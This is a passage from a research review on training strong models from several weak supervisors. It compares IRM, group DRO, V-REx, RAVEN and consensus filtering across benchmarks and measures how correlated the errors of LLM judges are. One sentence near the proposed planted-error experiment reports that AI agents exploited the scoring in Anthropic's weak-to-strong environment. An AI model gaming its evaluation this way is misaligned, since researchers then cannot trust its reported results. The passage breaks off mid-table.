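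Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that many of the methods turn into ERM when their penalty is small enough, so tuning can switch the penalty off. Scores this close therefore do not show that the objectives themselves led to the same solution as ERM. On Colored MNIST, the outcome depended on how the settings were chosen. With settings chosen on the test source, which a real user could not do, IRM reached 67.7%, V-REx 67.0%, group DRO 61.1% and ERM 57.8%. Even with settings chosen this way, ERM had the highest average of the four over all seven datasets.

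DomainBed is weaker evidence against using these objectives on supervisors than it first appears. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in Colored MNIST the source affects how images relate to labels, whereas in the other datasets it probably changes only the images. Ahuja and colleagues showed that IRM and ERM converge on the same answer when only the inputs change, so their theory predicts similar scores on real photographs. By contrast, when supervisors label the same items, only the labels change. It is also unclear how much scores on the benchmark could improve, because nobody knows the best accuracy that a network trained only on photographs could reach on cartoons.

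Later comparisons gave similar results. In 2024 Wong and colleagues repeated the test on the five datasets of real images, using fixed features from a network trained with ERM. ERM averaged 62.0%, group DRO 61.9%, V-REx 61.0% and IRM 60.1%, and without DomainNet all four were within half a point of one another. Grunenwald and colleagues reported large gains for IRM in 2026, but on text in which they already knew what the cue was.

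### WILDS

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets from practical applications in which accuracy really does drop on data from a new place, time or person. An ERM model that detects tumours in tissue images, for example, was right 93.2% of the time on hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% on a new one. Many of the datasets also have far more environments than DomainBed's, including over 200 camera traps and over 5,300 code repositories. The table compares the methods on the test data. Higher is better, but the measure varies between tasks. (For household wealth it is a correlation multiplied by 100.)

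| Task | Environments | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in photographs | Camera traps | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue images | Hospitals | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatments of cells | Experimental batches | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads in photographs | Photography sessions | 51.2 | not tested | 47.9 |
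| Toxic comments | Identities mentioned | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | Years | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Household wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | 45 | 43 | 39 |
| Star ratings of products | Reviewers | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | Repositories | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM scored best of the three methods on nine of the ten tasks, though the comparison did not include V-REx. By Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, 200 camera traps could expose many more cues than DomainBed's handful of sources. IRM still scored only half as much as ERM on the camera-trap data, so having enough environments is evidently not sufficient for IRM to match ERM.

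On the satellite images of land use and most of the other datasets, tuning selected the weakest IRM penalty available. Better data helped far more than any training objective. When the researchers replaced half of the training images with an equal number from later years, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

### Known subgroups and known cues

Toxic comment detection is the exception in the table. Each group consists of the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The groups are based on identity because classifiers tend to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The score is the accuracy on the worst group. ERM classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

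IRM reached 66.3%, but *WILDS* attributes the gain to rebalancing, because the code sampled rare groups more often than they occur in the data. Sagawa and colleagues' results on bird photographs fit this explanation, since sampling every group equally often achieved most of group DRO's gain there.

Rebalancing works in these benchmarks because each group combines a label with a cue. The bird photographs fall into four groups, waterbirds and landbirds on water and on land. If all four count equally, the background matches the bird half the time, so it carries no information about the label and the model has to rely on the bird itself. Group DRO ends up with similar weights, because the loss is highest in the small groups where the background doesn't match the bird. Groups defined by hospital or camera trap do not identify the cue in this way.

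A known cue can even help against errors that all supervisors share. Take the ten judges who all favour long answers, whose average label of 0.4T + 0.6C (T for the truth, C for length) misled every objective when the judges were the environments. But suppose that somebody suspects length. We can then sort the labelled answers into four groups by their length and by the judges' label:

| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
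|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 40% | 10% |
| Short answers | 10% | 40% |

If we give the four groups equal weight, the best prediction under squared loss is about 0.73T + 0.27C, which is right on every answer. Group DRO on the same groups gives about 0.62T + 0.38C, which is also right on every answer. Neither method needs gold labels or a dissenting judge. A judge who calls a short answer right, or a long one wrong, can only be going by the truth, and rebalancing gives those labels more weight.

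If the student can predict which answers the judges will rate by length, it could still learn to copy the judges on those answers. Most importantly, someone has to think of the cue. If nobody suspects a shared error, nobody can form the groups needed to remove it, so it remains.

### Amazon reviewers

Amazon-WILDS, one of the WILDS datasets, consists of product reviews, and its environments are the reviewers, who also supply the labels. A DistilBERT model uses the text of a review to predict how many stars, from one to five, the reviewer gave. The training set contains 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test set contains 75 reviews by each of 1,334 others. To measure how well the model does on the reviewers it predicts worst, *WILDS* ranks reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews and reports the accuracy at the 10th percentile. The table gives accuracies in percent.

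| Method | 10th percentile, familiar reviewers | 10th percentile, new reviewers | Average, new reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.3 | 53.8 | 71.9 |
| IRM | 54.7 | 52.4 | 70.5 |
| Group DRO | 55.8 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| Equal weight for each star rating | 54.4 | 52.0 | 68.6 |

None of the alternatives improved on ERM, even for the reviewers that group DRO should protect. Group DRO's 10th-percentile accuracy on new reviewers is lower than ERM's, but the gap is smaller than the variation between training runs (about 0.8 points). Its average accuracy is also lower, by too much for that variation to explain.

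Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. If all of them were equally predictable, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so reviewers do differ. One reason may be that some people's wording is a poor guide to their ratings. One reviewer gave five stars to shoes while complaining that the colour fades very quickly, and another gave four stars to a product that worked well but tilted slightly. Giving more weight to a reviewer whose ratings are hard to predict from the text has the same drawback as giving more weight to a careless supervisor.

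One can test for this by training a model on the worst-served group alone. If it does no better there, the group's labels are hard to predict and the weighting was not the problem. Each Amazon reviewer had written too few reviews for this test, but *WILDS* describes a case where it was possible. Researchers used records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training specifically on the worst-served groups did not help. The researchers concluded that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

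Unlike weak supervision, the Amazon test has no correct label apart from the one the reviewer gave, so a model scores well by predicting reviewers' habits and gets no credit for judging the product better than they did. Each reviewer also writes the text, so its style may reveal who wrote it. *WILDS* cites earlier work on language tasks in which models did well on the crowdworkers who had supplied much of the training data and failed on new ones, which suggests that the models had learned individual habits. In the Amazon test, IRM's invariance penalty, which should reduce this problem, made little difference. Average accuracy fell by 2.8 points from familiar to new reviewers under ERM and by 2.4 points under IRM.

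### Game players who rate their own arousal

*The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (Makantasis, Pinitas and colleagues, 2022) used invariance to decide which annotators to trust. Fifty people each played three shooting games for two minutes, then watched the recording and marked how aroused they had felt from moment to moment. Nobody else annotated the same recordings. Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model rely on agreement between annotators, so they cannot help here, but comparing relationships across people still can.

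The researchers cut each recording into three-second windows and used a neural network to summarize the images in each window as 768 numbers. They then paired windows from the same session and labelled each pair by which window the player had found more arousing. They dropped pairs with only a small difference, which left about 50,000 pairs per game.

For each player, the researchers recorded whether each of the 768 features correlated positively or negatively with the labels. They then used a standard outlier-detection algorithm to flag players whose pattern of signs was unlike the majority's. It flagged 16 of the 50 players in each of two games, Heist and Shootout, and 8 in the third, Topdown. The researchers kept only the features whose correlation had the same sign for at least a chosen share of the remaining players. A share of 70% worked best and left between 120 and 178 features.

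A simple linear classifier was tested on one player at a time after being trained on the others, a task on which guessing would score 50%. Removing the outliers raised accuracy by more than 14% in one game and more than 6.5% in the other two. The table compares groups of equal size, so the number of players does not explain the differences. Its last row uses all the remaining players and only the stable features.

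| Players used for training and testing | Heist | Topdown | Shootout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as outliers | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Same number, drawn from all 50 players | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Same number, drawn from the players kept | 67% | 62% | 76% |
| All players kept, stable features only | 71% | 67% | 82% |

Part of the improvement may come from a change in the test. The classifiers in different rows were tested on different players, and discarding people whose labels are hard to predict raises the average even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on 34 players and 50% of the time on the other 16. Dropping the 16 raises its average from 67% to 75%. The step from the third row to the last, which adds both more players and the choice of features, does not have this problem, because both rows draw on the players who were kept.

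A more basic weakness is that nobody has gold labels for arousal, so accuracy here means agreement with what the players reported. The players who were removed may have annotated carelessly, or they may have responded to the games differently from the majority, and we cannot tell which from the data. Makantasis and colleagues suggest sorting players into several clusters in future, so that fewer are left out.

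The method could do harm when supervisors share a bias. In the earlier example, where nine judges favour long answers and one favours short ones, the truth correlates positively with all ten judges' labels, and length correlates positively with the labels of nine. The method would discard the tenth judge as an outlier, and with it the only evidence against length as a cue. Even if it kept that judge, length would still pass the 70% test because its correlation would have the same sign for 90% of the panel. IRM would reject length because it compares the strength of the relationship as well as its direction.

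Comparing only signs does have an advantage when supervisors differ in accuracy. A careless supervisor's labels correlate with the truth more weakly than an accurate one's, but the correlation has the same sign. The truth therefore passes this test but fails IRM's exact test.

### Learning a reward from several demonstrators

People can also supervise a model by demonstrating a task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical measure of success, from the demonstrations, and a system can then learn how to act by maximizing that reward. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats each demonstrator as an environment. It assumes that all demonstrators pursue the same underlying goal but have their own preferences, and it adds the IRMv1 penalty so that the learned reward reflects only the goal.

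In the simplest version, the penalty for a demonstrator is the squared difference between the average features of that person's demonstrations and the average features of the behaviour that the learned reward predicts. The predicted average is the same for everyone, so the penalty can be zero for all demonstrators only if their demonstrations have the same average features. If some people reach a destination through one corridor and some through another, the feature "reaches the destination" passes this test but "is in the left corridor" does not. A habit that all the demonstrators share would also pass.

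The first experiment used a small grid in which three groups of simulated experts took different routes from one corner to the opposite corner. One route had far more demonstrations than the others. Ordinary training on the pooled demonstrations overfitted to the demonstrated routes. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected all the routes and gave more useful guidance towards the goal.

The second experiment used five simulated robots. The researchers learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, changed physical properties such as the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, and then used the reward to train a controller from scratch. When they varied the mass, the penalty improved performance across a wide range of changes for three robots and did not worsen it for the other two.

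Unlike the arousal study, this one could check its results against the true reward, which the simulator contains. But the demonstrators were software controllers, and the researchers varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to the actions. Such noise is easier to remove than a bias that most people share. The researchers also reported the three best penalty strengths for each robot, which no one could have identified without the true reward.

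### Serving several groups or finding one truth

Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that differences between people are deviations from a common goal. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* instead assumes that groups want different things and that a model should serve each of them. It applies group DRO to direct preference optimization and related methods.

The main experiment used survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology, with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred answer was the one most people there had chosen, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, and named the country in each prompt. Compared with ordinary preference training, the robust version lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the country where the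 model did worst, and it narrowed the gap between countries. It gave most of the extra weight to the two countries where the model was least accurate at the start.

In simulations, the robust method also helped when two groups were equal in size but had different preferences, a case where weighting groups by size has no effect. The paper acknowledges that the method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance.

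These results do not carry over to weak supervision. If a model predicts one country's opinions badly, it needs to improve on that country, but a student may fit one supervisor's labels badly because those labels are wrong.

The two aims can even rank the same students in opposite orders. Suppose supervisor A is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and supervisor B on 60%, and that their mistakes are predictable. A student that always gives the correct answer matches 90% of A's labels and 60% of B's. A second student, which uses the supervisor's identity to copy that supervisor's answers, matches 100% of both. The second student ranks higher on worst-group agreement with the supervisors' labels, with 100% against the first student's 60%. The first student ranks higher on gold labels, where it scores 100% while the second is wrong on 10% of A's questions and 40% of B's.

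In many labelling tasks, the labels reflect both taste and error. When a judge prefers the longer of two answers, that may be a taste the model should respect or a mistake about which answer is correct, and the label does not show which. Narrower questions can reduce the ambiguity. For instance, the dataset of toxic comments also has separate labels for threats, insults, obscenity and attacks on an identity.

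## Experiments that train a strong model on several weak ones

In experiments where small models supervise a student on tasks with gold labels, researchers can count how many of the supervisors' mistakes the student repeats, so they don't confuse error with taste. Most of these experiments use a single supervisor. When researchers use several, they usually try to identify the best supervisor or the most reliable labels, rather than look for a student that fits every supervisor equally well.

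### One weak supervisor

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 public language datasets, which they converted to yes-or-no questions, as well as on chess puzzles and the chat-response preferences that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied by task.

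| Task | Performance gap recovered with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but up to 0.4 or more when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Chat preferences | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

On chess, larger students recovered less of the gap. Training in smaller steps, with each model labelling data for a somewhat larger one, helped on chess but brought little or no improvement on the other tasks.

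The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that copied no mistakes would agree with its supervisor only on items the supervisor got right, so its agreement rate could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it on 80% of items, the student must have copied mistakes on at least 10% of items, which is a third of the supervisor's errors.

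Students copied their supervisors more as training went on. On chat preferences, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked, which requires gold labels to detect, would have raised the score by about 0.05 on chat preferences and 0.15 on the language datasets.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. The added term raised the median score on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In early experiments with simulated supervisors, students also did better when the supervisors' errors were harder to imitate.

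Burns and colleagues describe weak supervision as a difficult case of removing an unknown bias. They mention group DRO and reducing the variance of the loss among existing methods for countering bias. With only one supervisor, though, these methods have no separate sets of labels to compare.

### RAVEN

Jeon and colleagues developed RAVEN, a method for supervisors that must label unfamiliar data. They trained small image models on pictures from one set of camera traps, hospitals or years, then had them label pictures from others to train a larger student. Plain training on such labels often fails. The earlier figure of 11 failures on 19 image corruptions averages two set-ups. There were 6 failures with an off-the-shelf weak model and 14 with weak models whose last layer the researchers had retrained.

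The weak models shared one architecture and differed mainly in their random seeds. Their accuracies were within about two points of one another on familiar data but varied much more on unfamiliar data, so it mattered which one the student learned from.

RAVEN keeps the student's pretrained network fixed and trains a linear classifier on top. The training target for each item is a weighted average of the weak models' predicted probabilities, with positive weights that add up to 1. For the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training, RAVEN weights the models equally and uses only the items on which they all give the same answer. It then uses all the items, and every step adjusts both the classifier and the weights to bring the student's predictions and the targets closer together. The table gives percent accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the methods that combine weak models use three.

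| Task | Weak models, average | Student of one weak model | Student of three, equal weights | RAVEN | Student trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at camera traps | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tumours in tissue images | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

On average, RAVEN recovered 0.16 of the performance gap, compared with 0.10 for equal weights and 0.02 for a single supervisor. Jeon and colleagues describe the gain over equal weights as a 55% improvement, but most of the gap remains. On the corrupted images, RAVEN's score was positive for 17 of the 19 corruptions, but below 0.01 for eight of those 17.

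The results on text were better. On product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, an 8-billion-parameter student trained with RAVEN recovered 0.75 of the gap, compared with 0.11 when trained with a single supervisor. Some of the other scores reflect very small differences. On American medical exam questions, for instance, a 7-billion-parameter student's score of 0.43 corresponds to a gain of 0.8 percentage points.

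RAVEN's weights move in the opposite direction from those of group DRO. Because averaging the labels amounts to averaging the supervisors' losses, the loss for a fixed student is lowest when all the weight is on the supervisor whose labels the student already fits best. Using Rₑ(f) for the student's risk on supervisor e's labels, we can compare the two objectives in the image experiments:

RAVEN: minimize over f: minₑ Rₑ(f)

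Group DRO: minimize over f: maxₑ Rₑ(f)

RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate weak model. A student trained only on that model's labels recovered 0.15 of the gap, and RAVEN did about as well. Identifying the most accurate weak model directly requires gold labels, so RAVEN's main achievement is to find a good supervisor without them.

Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the weak models' combined answer usually matches that of the most accurate model, which is also the most confident. The student first learns the combined answer, and the weight then moves to the weak model closest to it. On two of the three image tasks, some runs favoured a less accurate model. The weak models' accuracies varied more in those runs than in the successful ones, so the choice of weak model mattered more.

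The assumption fails for the earlier panel of nine judges who favour long answers and one who favours short ones. On more than 99.9% of the answers on which all ten agree, judging by length gives the same result as judging by truth, so the student cannot learn from the first phase of training which of the two to use. If it then relies on length at all, it fits the nine judges better than the tenth, so the weight shifts to the nine and the student ends up judging by length.

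Starting with unanimous items also trains the strong model on any errors that all the supervisors share. When Kohli's nine language models all agreed on a label, it was wrong about 9% of the time. This initial phase also gave RAVEN only a modest benefit, since RAVEN still recovered 0.14 of the gap without it.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds may not produce the variety found among human annotators. They also tried weak models with different architectures and weak models trained on different sources. RAVEN recovered about 0.10 of the gap in both cases, while equal weights recovered 0.03 and 0.05.

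### Other ways to combine weak models

Li and Cai note that methods for combining weak models typically use weights chosen by hand or by rule of thumb. A Bayesian method by Cui and colleagues instead estimates how uncertain each label is from the spread of the weak models' answers, so that the student learns less from items the weak models disagree on. In Jeon and colleagues' own implementation, this method recovered 0.11 of the gap on camera traps and 0.05 on tissue images, but did slightly worse than the weak models on satellite images. It also did worse than the weak models on all seven text comparisons, though the implementation may be part of the reason. It came second to RAVEN when the weak models had different architectures, so it may work better when supervisors differ more.

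Co-supervised learning, by Liu and Alahi, uses a hierarchy of specialists. In the version that Jeon and colleagues tested, the student first learns from a weak model trained on all the sources, then from models each trained on half of them, and then from narrower specialists. For each item, the method uses the specialist label that best matches the student's current prediction. With five to seven weak models, it recovered an average of 0.12 of the gap on the three image tasks, compared with 0.19 for RAVEN with the same number of models. Choosing the label closest to the student's prediction can reinforce a mistake the student has already learned.

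Agrawal and colleagues build their ensemble with AdaBoost, which trains models one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Jeon and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison. It suits the problem well because it pushes each new supervisor to avoid earlier ones' mistakes, which should leave fewer shared errors. But it needs gold labels to identify those mistakes, and it can correct only the kinds of mistake that occur in the gold-labelled data.

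### Keeping only the labels that supervisors agree on

Another approach is to discard doubtful labels. Chan and colleagues, who trained a model to grade biological reasoning, checked whether their six automatic supervisors agreed on a step and whether the supervisors also agreed on the 20 most similar steps elsewhere in the data. These two checks divide the steps into four kinds.

Chan and colleagues then trained a grader on 100,000 chains of reasoning with a balanced mix of the four kinds. They used it to pick the best of eight candidate answers about a type of cell that was absent from its training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for a grader trained on all 351,000 chains. A grader trained only on steps that passed both tests scored about 64% and used 62% of the step labels. Adding steps that the supervisors disagreed on but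 whose neighbours were uncontroversial improved the result further.

The experiment therefore shows that much of the data was unnecessary, but it gives little evidence that filtering made the grader more accurate. All six supervisors used models from the same family, Qwen3, and all were given the correct final answer, which human supervisors of a more capable model would not have. The second test also does not protect against shared errors. If all the supervisors misjudge a class of similar steps in the same way, those steps pass both tests.

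Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained eight students on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge, using only the questions that two weak models answered the same way. Five did better than students trained on randomly chosen questions, but the three largest Qwen students did worse. The largest reached 85.1%, compared with 86.0% when trained on randomly chosen questions.

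Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a different filter, a small network trained to estimate from a weak model's internal state whether the model's answer was correct. This filter outperformed random selection for all eight students. With one of the two weak models as supervisor, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. Five of the eight students did about as well as students trained on gold labels, and one did significantly better. The small network learned from gold labels on a different set of questions, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess. It can detect some errors that all supervisors share, because it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

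Consensus filtering cannot be combined with training across supervisors, because it removes the only items that could reveal a private error. If we keep only unanimous items, every supervisor's dataset is identical, so all three objectives give the same result as ERM.

### Weak-to-strong training with a spurious cue

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how one weak supervisor passes on its reliance on a spurious cue to a student. The supervisor learns from a small set of gold labels and labels a larger set for the student. In both sets, most examples have the usual combination of label and cue, such as a cow on grass. The share that do not may differ between the sets.

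Their theory covers linear regression on features from pretrained models. The student and its supervisor can both represent the truth, but the student separates it from the cue more cleanly and so needs fewer examples to learn the task. If the minority share is the same in both sets, the student outperforms its supervisor once it has enough labels. The gain is larger when the two models represent the cue differently. If the shares differ, the student may fail to outperform its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

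Collecting more minority examples for the student can also reduce the gain, because the difference is squared. For example, cows away from grass might appear in 5% of the supervisor's training pictures but half of the student's. The supervisor has then trained on few such pictures, yet its labels for them make up half of the student's training labels.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train the student on all the weak labels, select the examples on which it is most confident, and train it again on those. The second round uses a loss that gives less influence to labels to which the student assigns low probability. The method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. Across ten pairs of models and several image benchmarks, it outperformed ordinary weak-to-strong training, particularly when the minority shares differed widely. But a student can be confident in a mistake that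 its supervisor makes consistently, so the method may leave such mistakes in place.

### A test with planted errors

A short literature search found no experiment that applies IRM, group DRO or V-REx across several weak supervisors to train a stronger student. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) adds IRM to learning from demonstrations, but its environments are different settings rather than demonstrators with different faults. Guo and colleagues guard against uncertainty about the true label, but not against poor performance on the annotator whose labels the model fits worst. The closest work is by Ovinnikov and colleagues, who learned a reward from demonstrations instead of training a more capable student on labels.

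Planted errors would make a direct test possible. Suppose that six supervisors label the same yes-or-no items, and that each gives the true label with probability 0.4. Otherwise, a careless supervisor tosses a coin and a biased one goes by length, which is unrelated to the truth. All six are then 70% accurate. With T for the truth and C for the length cue, their average labels are:

careless: 0.4T

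biased: 0.4T + 0.6C

The experiment would vary the number of biased supervisors. The table gives the student's predicted accuracy with unlimited data, assuming the student can represent both the truth and the cue.

| Biased supervisors | Pooling or majority vote | RAVEN's weighting | IRM, group DRO, or V-REx with very large β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 of 6 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
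| 6 of 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

RAVEN's weighting fails even with three biased supervisors because their labels are easier to predict than those of the careless supervisors. Pooling already works with three biased supervisors, and every method fails with six, so the informative case is five, where the labels of one careless but unbiased supervisor should be enough for the three objectives to remove the cue.

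Further runs could test known weaknesses. If the sixth supervisor is 95% accurate instead of 70%, IRMv1 and V-REx with strong penalties should give the cue 0.83 times as much weight as the truth. With unlimited data, the student would still answer correctly, but sampling error could easily reverse some of its answers. Another series could gradually increase the number of separate biases among the supervisors, since six supervisors can expose at most five biases.

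To make the supervisors more realistic, researchers could fine-tune small models on labels altered according to these rules and have them label new items. They would need to sample each label from the model's predicted probabilities, because always taking the most likely label would remove a careless supervisor's random errors and make a biased one follow length every time. The cue should also be easy for the student to learn, because if students have trouble imitating the supervisors' errors, every method may look good.

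The student should not see which supervisor gave a label. A sensible first experiment trains a linear classifier on fixed features, as in RAVEN, and a second fine-tunes the whole network to see whether memorization removes the benefit. One control randomly shuffles each item's labels among the supervisors. If IRM, group DRO or V-REx still beats pooling after this, the improvement does not come from comparing supervisors.

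Overall accuracy would not be enough to judge the result, so researchers should also report how often the student repeats errors unique to one weak supervisor and how often it repeats errors that supervisors share. They should use gold labels only for this final scoring, not for choosing settings. Anthropic has released datasets, baselines and a software environment for weak-to-strong research, which could make the test easier to run. In Anthropic's own experiments in that environment, AI agents found unexpected ways to exploit the scoring, so any agents that help with the test should not have access to the gold labels or to scores based on them.

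## Measured error correlation among language models and people

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment choose how much the supervisors' mistakes overlap, but with real supervisors they have to measure it. Several studies have measured this overlap for language models, while there is much less evidence about people. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a panel of nine or even 32 of them provides about as much information as two independent judges.

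### Four measures

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both models miss 12 of the same questions, and on 9 of those they choose the same wrong option.

The simplest measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is 75% here. Models that chose wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. This measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

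Error correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two models' scores, where each answer scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 4 questions. They are both wrong on 12, so the correlation is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if they had chosen different wrong options every time.

Agreement corrected for accuracy compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

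(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The two models agree on 81 questions, and independent models of the same accuracy would agree on about 65, so the score is 0.45. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called CAPA that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

For a whole panel, we can calculate the effective number of supervisors. If n supervisors have equally variable errors and every pair has an error correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single supervisor. The number of independent supervisors with the same variance is therefore:

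n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine judges with a pairwise correlation r of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8r) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.56.

### Comparisons of hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

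| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have by choosing wrong answers at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

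In a regression on Hugging Face data, two models' agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, about 8 points higher if they shared an architecture, and about 5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, higher accuracy added about 13 points and a shared company added 2.

Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. If this trend continues, supervisors will share more errors as they improve, but neither study covers models released since early 2025.

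A more recent test of common sense seems to show the opposite. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), the five most similar pairs among 12 models all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. However, the paper plots the share of questions that both models failed. A model that rarely fails has a low share with every other model, so this result may reflect accuracy more than unusual mistakes.

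### Similarity between supervisor and student

The student's own mistakes also affect how much it gains from a supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The more similar the two models were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, so that difference explained much of the pattern.

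The students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and 82.5% after. The supervisors averaged 79.2%, and students trained on gold labels averaged 86.3%. The students therefore recovered a little under half of the gap between the supervisors and the students trained on gold labels.

The weakly trained student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that a gold-trained student got right and the supervisor got wrong, and 42.2% of those that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained student got wrong. So the students also learned things from their supervisors that they would not have learned from gold labels. A student that was right whenever either its supervisor or its gold-trained counterpart was right would have reached 89.2% accuracy. These results are a reason to choose supervisors that differ from the student as well as from one another, although the study shows only a correlation.

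### Panels of judges

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli's nine judges of sentence pairs. Correlations between any two judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and all nine provided only 2.18. The table includes three more tasks, and its last column shows the accuracy of a majority vote in a simulation where the judges err independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Nine independent judges |
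|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

A method that used the correlations between judges to set their weights closed 21% of the gap between the last two columns on RewardBench, while the Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11%. On AlphaNLI, however, the method did worse than a simple majority vote. *CARE* (2026) tries to model the causes of shared errors directly, as hidden factors that affect every judge, such as a preference for long answers. Kohli doubts that such methods can overcome the limit set by so few effective votes.

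A larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave Kohli's first three tasks to 32 models and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. If the goal is to estimate how human opinion divides on each item, rather than to match the majority, the same 32 models are worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check product data for online shops, combining models and prompts to make 21 judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge, so a panel can improve accuracy even when its number of effective votes is low.

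### What the effective number misses

The effective number was designed for averaging, and it is a poor guide to whether training across supervisors will work. For example, the earlier panel has ten judges who all favour long answers, and a second panel replaces one of them with a careless judge who is equally accurate but makes mistakes at random. The last column assumes unlimited data and a student that can represent both the truth and length.

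| Panel | Effective votes | Answers that all ten get wrong | Accuracy of a student trained with IRM, group DRO or strong V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten who favour long answers | 2.1 | 0.3% | 50% |
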